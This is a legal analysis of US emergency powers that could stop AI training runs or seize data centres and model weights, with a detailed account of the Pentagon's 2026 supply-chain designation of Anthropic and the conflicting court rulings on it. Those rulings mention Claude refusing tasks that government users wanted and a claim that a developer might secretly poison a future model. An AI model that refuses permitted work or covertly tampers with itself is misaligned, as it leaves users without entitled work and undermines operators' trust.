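The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the 1977 law behind most US economic sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency, IEEPA lets him "prevent or prohibit" almost any use of the property it covers. A person who willfully disobeys can get up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

IEEPA applies only if the threat comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States and a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property. Both conditions are easy to meet if a Chinese laboratory is training a model on rented chips in Texas, so the president could order the cloud company to close the laboratory's account. An executive order from January 2021 already relies on the Act to let the Commerce Department restrict some foreign customers' accounts with American cloud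 companies.

The conditions are much harder to meet if the developer and the cloud company are both American. Officials could look for a foreign interest among the developer's shareholders. Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). Courts have read "any interest" broadly in cases about terrorist financing. But shareholders don't normally own a company's chips or model weights, and the Treasury usually treats a company's property as frozen only if sanctioned people own at least half of the company.

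The foreign-threat condition is a bigger obstacle. If a model was dangerous because of how an American company had trained it, the threat would be domestic. The threat would plainly come from abroad if foreign spies had stolen the model or tampered with its training.

IEEPA also doesn't let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The exemption wouldn't protect a training run inside the United States, because nothing crosses the border. It would matter if the president wanted to stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model, or foreigners from using an American one.

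A chatbot's answers look a lot like informational material. Model weights are harder to classify because anyone can copy and publish them like a book, but people use them to run software rather than reading them. The government could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover some exports that other laws control.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited the president's power under IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had put tariffs on goods from most of the world, relying on the Act's power to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that this power didn't include a power to tax imports.

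Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase. Courts applying the doctrine are more suspicious of a power that nobody has found in the statute before. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the three, found no exception for emergency or national security laws, as Endrias and Rozenshtein recount. He called the "lack of historical precedent" for the tariffs a "telling indication" that the president had gone beyond the statute.

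That part of the opinion doesn't bind lower courts, because only three justices joined it. The other three in the majority rejected the tariffs by reading the statute in the ordinary way. But a president who wants to use an old law in a new way now has to justify that use under both approaches.

The ruling would do little to help a Chinese laboratory that had lost its cloud account. IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions, and presidents have used it to freeze foreign property since the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. An order to stop every large training run in the country would be much more vulnerable in court, because it would affect a huge industry and no president has used an emergency law that way. A judge might still hesitate to block the order if officials had good evidence that a particular model could cause mass casualties within days.

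### Closing a data centre as a communications facility

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities outright. Its rules for radio and for wires are different.

The president only has to proclaim a national emergency to shut down any radio station, or any device that emits radio waves and could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away. A running AI chip emits stray radio waves, but they couldn't be used for navigation.

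The President can close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. He couldn't honestly make that proclamation about a dangerous AI model unless a foreign power was involved.

The Act's definition of "wire communication" covers sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable, along with equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". A government lawyer could argue that, read literally, this includes data centres, because a data centre receives prompts and sends back writing by cable, and its chips exchange signals through thousands of cables of their own.

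But the same argument would cover any office with a computer network. It makes more sense that section 706 covers a data centre's network equipment but not its AI chips, because the chips do the computing and the transmission only supports it. The government would have a better argument that the section covers a data centre that answers the public's prompts than one that only trains models.

The government would have a stronger legal basis for closing the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. That would quickly cut off a model's customers and anyone else who depended on those cables. It wouldn't necessarily stop a training run inside a single building, because the chips can keep working without an outside connection. A run spread across several sites would be easier to interrupt.

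### Allocating a developer nothing

The DPA's allocation power doesn't require a war or a foreign threat. The Commerce Department's rules let the department order a firm to stop an activity, so it could direct a cloud company to stop supplying chips for a particular training run.

In October 1942, during the Second World War, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to shut so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals the military needed. If the Pentagon needed a developer's chips today, the Commerce Department could redirect them in much the same way, and any training run using them would stop as a side effect.

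An order that left the chips idle would be much harder to justify, because nobody else would get them. The government could answer that the Act lets the president allocate "to such extent" as he thinks necessary, which might mean giving a user nothing. It could add that national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a dangerous model might attack.

That argument isn't absurd, but it would use a law about supplying the military to control which AI models companies may build. After the tariff ruling, a court would probably want clearer language from Congress. Officials might try to avoid the problem by announcing that defense programs needed the chips, but the developer would then ask whether those programs actually used them.

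### Export licences and a proposed ban

The government has more power over foreign developers, and it can use that power without an emergency. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been getting around earlier export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

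The rule could slow training considerably. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Commerce has this influence because it licenses the export of American chips, but an American company doesn't need an export licence to train a model in the United States.

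Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to give the government power over domestic training too. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

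Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December. A formal emergency declaration by a president would only activate powers that Congress had already put in other statutes. The bill would create a new power to stop training, and because its ban would be permanent, the government could enforce it without waiting for an emergency.

### How the government labels a supplier a risk

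Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a technology supplier from its systems as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

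| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
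| Notice to the supplier | The statute doesn't require it | Before the decision, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court, with limits in some cases | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available.

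The government had rarely used these powers. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of no American company that the government had designated before Anthropic. They found one earlier public case, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with intelligence agencies.

Hegseth had gone further on 27 February, when he announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply Anthropic's computing power. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost the chips it needs to operate, and Hegseth would have come closer to shutting down an AI developer than anyone has under an emergency law.

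The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this part of his announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that the § 3252 designation didn't stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

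By then the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns, and one partner to switch to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in force.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the § 3252 designation was unlawful. She also ruled against Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and found that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out Trump's order for the whole government to stop using the company's products.

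She read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks, and a company that openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary planning sabotage. She thought the government's reading would let officials apply the label to any supplier they found "too arrogant or difficult" to trust.

The Pentagon's evidence was weak. Its reasoning came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures weren't available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, including the obvious option of no longer buying Claude.

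The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, which the government didn't dispute. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it, and that any software supplier could pose the same risk.

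She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But Anthropic had kept the two restrictions for two years while the Pentagon gave it a top-secret security clearance and praised its work.

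Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon could address it by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin's ruling expressly left it free to do.

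### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately because § 4713 cases go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

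On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law.

The majority relied mainly on two facts. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused something government users wanted. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The judges thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly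 and causing military operations to fail.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and then giving it a fair chance to object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, almost certainly because she thought Anthropic did not meet it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, she thought Anthropic did meet it, but the summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because that view would have supported the majority.

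### Why the courts disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the statutes' wording. Judge Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary", which the 2018 law doesn't use. That law refers to "any person", which plainly includes an American company, so Anthropic couldn't win the second case just by showing that it wasn't an adversary.

"Manipulate" is also a broader word than "subvert". A developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks arguably manipulates the model's design to "deny" the user a function. But the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had something underhand in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Endrias and Rozenshtein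 note that Congress feared foreign governments could control Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The majority's reading fits trained refusals better than contract terms. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two contractual limits when it signed, so those limits could hardly have surprised it. A refusal built into the model is harder to predict, and a commander might discover it at a bad moment. But the example the government kept citing in San Francisco was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, not the Pentagon's.

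The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. Judge Lin described the dispute over the overseas operation as a single Anthropic executive questioning how the military had used Claude. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. The majority saw the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would be reliable.

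The 2018 law lets an agency act before giving notice if it has an urgent national security reason. Judge Lin saw no urgency, and thought Anthropic could have cleared up the Pentagon's technical mistakes if officials had asked. She cited *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself had required notice before the Pentagon labelled a firm a Chinese military company.

The rulings conflict most directly on free speech, because the choice of statute can't explain their disagreement there. The majority described Anthropic's speech as support for AI regulation, while Judge Lin focused on its public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. In his memo, Michael complained about that criticism, which makes Judge Lin's account of the motive more convincing.

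The two rulings can still operate together. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Other agencies can buy Claude, and defense contractors can do business with Anthropic on other work.

### Calling a product both risky and essential

Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The threat and the designation aren't necessarily contradictory. An army can depend on a product and still doubt its maker's reliability, and it could respond by forcing better terms or by finding another supplier.

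Whether the positions are consistent depends on what the Pentagon feared. If it was worried only about the contractual limits, a DPA order could have removed them, but a limit stated openly in a contract isn't sabotage. If it thought Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude, forcing the company to supply more of it would have increased the danger. In San Francisco the government relied on the fear of tampering, which is harder to reconcile with Hegseth's threat.

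Officials also kept acting as though they trusted the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced his ban. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

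### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three D.C. Circuit judges, or the full court, to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

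The secretary must still make written findings, and a court can review them, so "virtually unchecked" is somewhat exaggerated. But if the ruling stands, the Pentagon won't need the DPA to pressure an AI company that refuses its terms. It can threaten to exclude the company, with an appeals court decision to support the threat.

The full D.C. Circuit may well rehear Anthropic's case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, and counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

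## Seizure, compensation and constitutional limits in the United States

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company still owned its models and ran its own business. Seizure goes further, because the government takes possession of a data centre, a company or a set of model weights. The president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize property, and the government must usually compensate the owner. The seizure laws now in force are much better suited to chip factories than to data centres or models.

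### Laws that allow seizure or use without consent

| Law | What the government can take | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | A plant, mine or other facility | A firm's failure to fill a compulsory order for military goods |
| 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | A manufacturing plant | A war or imminent war, and a firm's refusal to fill an order |
| 16 U.S.C. § 809 | A licensed hydropower project | The president's opinion that national safety demands it |
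| Eminent domain | Mainly land and buildings | Authority from Congress and a condemnation case |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Use of patents, copyrights and chip layouts | Nothing, but the owner can sue for payment |

Section 3816 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, is the most useful of these to the Pentagon in peacetime. It comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948. The president can place a compulsory order with a firm after determining only that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security. If the firm doesn't fill the order, he can take immediate possession of its facility and have an agency run it. Anyone who willfully refuses an order faces up to three years in prison, compared with one under the DPA. The section would stay in force if the DPA lapsed on 11 December.

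The order must be for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A missile's guidance chip qualifies, but rented computing time is probably a service, which the section doesn't mention. It is also unclear whether a trained model is an article. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that digital files weren't "articles" under a trade law, and a developer would cite that ruling.

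For orders above $25 million, the president must also notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous congressional session. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips for 60 days cost $86.4 million, so an order of that size would have to wait even if the section covered computing time.

Under section 3816, a facility counts as capable of producing something if the president determines that its owner could readily convert it, so a firm can't refuse just because it has never made the product. The DPA leaves open whether a firm can refuse for that reason.

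The government used an earlier version of this law to seize plants during the Second World War, and Justice Felix Frankfurter later listed the seizures in an appendix to a U.S. Supreme Court opinion. In 1943 the Navy took over a Remington Rand plant that was making poor bombsight parts and delivering them late. The next year it seized Lord Manufacturing, which had refused to sell at prices the Navy secretary considered fair.

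Section 4882 of the U.S. Code, on industrial mobilization, has no $25 million threshold and no waiting period, but it applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It doesn't define war, so a company could argue that Congress has to declare one, while the government could point to actual fighting, such as the 2026 conflict with Iran. The section covers plants that make, or could readily make, arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", so the government would also have to persuade a court that a data centre manufactures something.

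The hydropower law, in the U.S. Code (2015), could let officials take control of a dam that powers a data centre, but not the data centre itself. The government used the law in November 1941 to take over the Grand River Dam project in Oklahoma. IEEPA, the sanctions law, lets the president confiscate property during armed hostilities, but only from foreigners he determines were involved in them.

Eminent domain is the general power to take private property for public use. An agency authorized by Congress files a condemnation case and pays the owner. It might get a data centre's land and building this way, but federal condemnation laws mostly don't cover movable property such as chips. The DPA's requisition power once filled some of that gap, but it lapsed, and Congress formally repealed it in 2009.

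Even a lawful seizure might not give the government what it wants. Taking Anthropic's own premises, for example, wouldn't give the Pentagon the Amazon and Google chips that the company relies on.

### Patents, copyrights and model weights

Under section 1498 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, the government can use a patented invention or copyrighted work without a licence. The owner can't stop it and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention with the government's consent.

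The section also covers the protected layouts of semiconductor chips, so the Pentagon could ask an American factory to copy an Nvidia design, provided the factory was able to make the chip. The section doesn't apply to claims arising abroad, such as in Taiwan.

Section 1498 is much less useful for model weights, because it lets the government use something but doesn't make the owner hand over a copy. Weights also probably aren't copyrightable. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that they lack a human author because a mathematical training process produces them. Developers protect weights mainly as trade secrets, which section 1498 doesn't mention. A developer whose weights the government copied would therefore have to rely mostly on the Constitution.

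### The steel seizure of 1952

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), a former AI engineer's post on the aftermath of a government takeover, assumes that a "sufficiently motivated sovereign" can change whatever laws stand in its way. Congress can change most of them, but the leading case on emergency seizure concerns a president who tried to act without Congress.

In late 1951 American steel companies and their workers' union couldn't agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, which failed to settle it, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and nearly all its weapons needed steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's mills.

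Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the government, and the companies obeyed under protest and sued. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

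Two statutes, the Selective Service Act and the DPA, allowed seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. It called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes but rejected the idea in 1947.

The government then argued that the president could act as commander in chief. Black replied that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". In his view, Truman had made law by writing his own policy and ordering officials to carry it out. Earlier presidents had seized businesses without permission from Congress, but Black didn't think Congress had lost its power to decide as a result.

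### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority but wrote his own opinion, which also warned about emergency powers in general. Courts now rely on it more than on Black's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. **With Congress.** The president acts under express or implied authorization from Congress. His power is at its greatest, and a seizure gets "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour.
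2. **Without Congress.** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. **Against Congress.** The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided three ways to deal with such problems and Truman had used none of them.

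Suppose a president wants to take over a cluster of 50,000 AI chips owned by an American cloud company. If Congress had passed a law allowing the seizure of data centres, and the president followed it, he would be in the first category. The company would probably be paid but wouldn't get its cluster back until the government had finished with it.

If foreign hackers were about to steal a model from the cluster, the president might take control of it for 48 hours to stop them. Congress hasn't clearly dealt with such a short takeover, so the government could argue for the second category. It would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let a president suspend Americans' claims against Iran. No statute specifically authorized that, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

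The third category would apply if the Pentagon placed an $86.4 million order under section 3816 and seized the cluster the same day because the company refused. Congress requires notice and a waiting period for an order of that size, so the president would be skipping a procedure he found too slow, as Truman did.

The case is harder if a president wants the cluster for a long military project and cites no statute. Congress has written several narrow seizure laws and repealed a broader one, so its failure to authorize such a seizure looks deliberate, although the government could argue that Congress has never considered seizing AI clusters. A court would probably place the seizure in the third category.

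### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually start with the property's market value and measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The government must also have legal authority to take the property, and it owes compensation even when a valid statute authorizes the taking.

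Suppose the government lawfully takes 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. The owner had been renting them out for $3 each per hour, and the seizure causes a shortage that raises the market price to $5.

| Measure | Price per chip-hour | Compensation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owner's electricity and upkeep | $1 | $28.8 million |
| Price before the seizure | $3 | $86.4 million |
| Price after the seizure | $5 | $144 million |

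A court would most likely choose $3. In a 1949 case about a requisitioned tugboat, the Supreme Court held that the owner couldn't collect the part of a price rise that the government's wartime demand had caused. The cloud company might get something extra if its customers left for good. Also in 1949, the Court ruled that a laundry in Omaha could claim for the loss of its customers after the Army took over its plant for several years.

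The cloud company's customers would probably get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel mill's output, and a buyer lost a valuable contract with the mill. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. The same rule would apply to a developer whose training run stopped halfway, even if the delay cost it more than the chips were worth.

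Copied weights are harder to value, because the developer still has the original. Suppose a developer expects its model to earn $4 billion, and the government copies the weights and runs them on a classified network. The developer loses only the licence fee the government would have paid, perhaps $200 million. If the copy leaked, rivals could run the model too, and the developer might lose $3 billion.

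A 5% chance of a leak would add an expected loss of $150 million, for a total of $350 million, but nobody can reliably estimate that chance. If the court awarded only the licence fee and the copy leaked two years later, the developer would have to prove where the leak came from and persuade a court that the government should pay for a loss caused by a thief.

There is little law on such claims. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause. Musser explains that eliminating all of a property's economic value can automatically count as a taking, but otherwise courts balance the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. If the copy stays secret, the developer keeps most of the model's value, so the government would prefer the balancing test. The developer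 could reply that copying its weights is much closer to seizing property than to regulating it.

The pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto* sent valuation disputes to arbitration first, and the Court accepted this. Congress could do the same for model weights, with arbitrators cleared to see classified information. The developer would then know where to bring its claim, though the value of a secret would still be hard to calculate.

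The government may owe nothing if it destroys property in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court denied oil companies compensation for depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up to stop the Japanese from using them. Officials who deleted a dangerous model during an attack would rely on that case, but it would help them much less if they kept a copy to use.

Taking a whole company would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates must benefit humanity. But according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), forcing AI firms to hand over stock would violate the Takings Clause. The Trump administration has instead acquired stakes in companies with their formal consent. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, it bought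 Intel shares with money from a semiconductor subsidy law and required a stake in U.S. Steel as a condition of allowing a foreign takeover. Lawfare adds that some companies may agree under duress, but that signing a deal makes it harder for a company to claim a taking.

### How a national emergency begins and ends

A declaration under the *National Emergencies Act* of 1976 only activates powers in other statutes, such as IEEPA, so a president who declared a national emergency over AI wouldn't gain a general power to seize data centres. Section 3816 doesn't require a declaration.

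The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency. To declare one, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register. The U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order* also requires him to name the laws he intends to use, though he can add more later. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, which he can do as often as he likes.

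Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act because old emergencies never seemed to end. In the early 1970s a Senate committee set out to study the emergency Truman had declared in December 1950, the only one it knew was still in force. Truman had cited that emergency in his order seizing the steel mills. The committee found three others still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

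The 1976 Act originally let the House and Senate end an emergency by majority votes, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't use such "legislative vetoes" to control the executive. Congress then changed the Act to require a joint resolution, as Above the Law (2019) recounts. The president can veto a joint resolution, so ending an emergency against his wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. *Chadha* probably also invalidates the part of section 3816 that lets one chamber block a large order, though the notice and waiting period might survive.

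The votes on President Trump's tariffs against Canada show how hard it is for Congress to end an emergency over a president's veto. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs, but overriding a veto would have taken 66 of those 99 votes. The House passed a similar resolution on 11 February 2026, and CFR's *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted that Trump would veto it if it reached him.

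The Act also requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" every six months, but Congress has treated this as optional and rarely done it. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. President Biden signed it in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency.

Some members of Congress want to require the president to win a vote to continue an emergency instead. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a Senate bill that would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A June 2026 House bill, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would require Congress to approve each renewal. Under either bill, a president would need majorities in both chambers to keep an AI emergency in force.

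### How much the courts can do

The Supreme Court decided the steel companies' case very quickly, 55 days after the seizure. A trial judge had ruled for the companies on 30 April, after 22 days, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the mills stayed under government control until June. A 60-day seizure of computing time would have been almost over by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

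Most companies would obey while they sued, as the steel companies did, and winning later might not undo the harm. A court could order the government to return a data centre and delete its copies of a model's weights. But officials would still know what they had learned from the weights, and the developer would have trouble checking whether copies remained on a classified network.

The right to compensation can also make it harder to stop a seizure. If a company can get paid later, the government will argue that a judge has no reason to block the seizure now. That argument failed in *Youngstown*, partly because the Court doubted that the companies could recover money for an unauthorized seizure and because their losses would be hard to measure. The argument would be much stronger if Congress had authorized the seizure and set up a way to pay the company.

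A developer trying to protect a secret must also show the court what is at risk. Musser describes a suit that Elon Musk's xAI filed in December 2025 against a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. On 4 March 2026, two months after the law took effect, a judge refused to block it because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any actual trade secrets. xAI appealed. Baker warns that litigation can itself expose trade secrets, so a developer may have to risk revealing some secrets to protect others.

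Judges tend to defer to the president on whether a threat is serious, but are more willing to decide whether a statute allows his response. In *Youngstown*, the Court didn't question that the Korean War required steel. Deference varies widely between judges, though, and two courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's designations.

Baker expected disputes over using the DPA on AI to produce at least six kinds of challenge:

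- The government is using the Act for something other than national defense.
- The order doesn't follow the Act or its regulations.
- The order violates the First Amendment right to free speech.
- It violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures.
- It violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and due process.
- The power has fallen into disuse and no longer exists.

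The second challenge is usually the most promising, because a judge can accept it without disputing the president's view of the danger. The first challenge is weak for military work. The free-speech challenge is strongest against forced retraining. The Fourth Amendment would matter more if officials entered a developer's premises or copied its files than if they ordered computing time. A Fifth Amendment claim may lead to a payment years later without stopping the order.

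The argument from disuse is the weakest. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to enforce laws from the 1870s against a Washington restaurant that refused to serve Black customers, although officials had ignored those laws for decades. A company couldn't expect to defeat an order under section 3816 just by showing that nobody had used the section for years.

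## Comparable powers in other countries

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and China all have emergency laws that could apply to AI chips or data centres, but none works quite like the DPA. An American contracting officer can put a priority rating on a purchase without an emergency, while officials elsewhere usually have to wait for a shortage, an attack, a disaster or a threat to the state. Even then, the law may cover chips but not data centres, or the reverse.

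One way to compare countries' powers is to ask, as in the earlier US example, whether a government could get 20,000 AI chips from a domestic cloud company for 60 days.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

The Netherlands used an emergency law on the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. They can't run AI models, but a modern car needs hundreds of them. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sends most of them to a plant in Dongguan, China, which cuts them into chips, then packages and tests the chips.

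On 30 September Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act. Parliament passed the act in 1952, during post-war reconstruction, and no minister had used it before, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). In *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the government cited "serious governance shortcomings" at Nexperia and said it wanted to ensure the company's products stayed available in an emergency. It had indications that the chief executive was moving assets and intellectual property to a foreign entity.

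The order let the government block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's interests, its future as a Dutch and European company, or important technological capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns*. Ordinary production could continue. The law firm Loyens & Loeff writes in *Government intervention* that the order could last at most a year.

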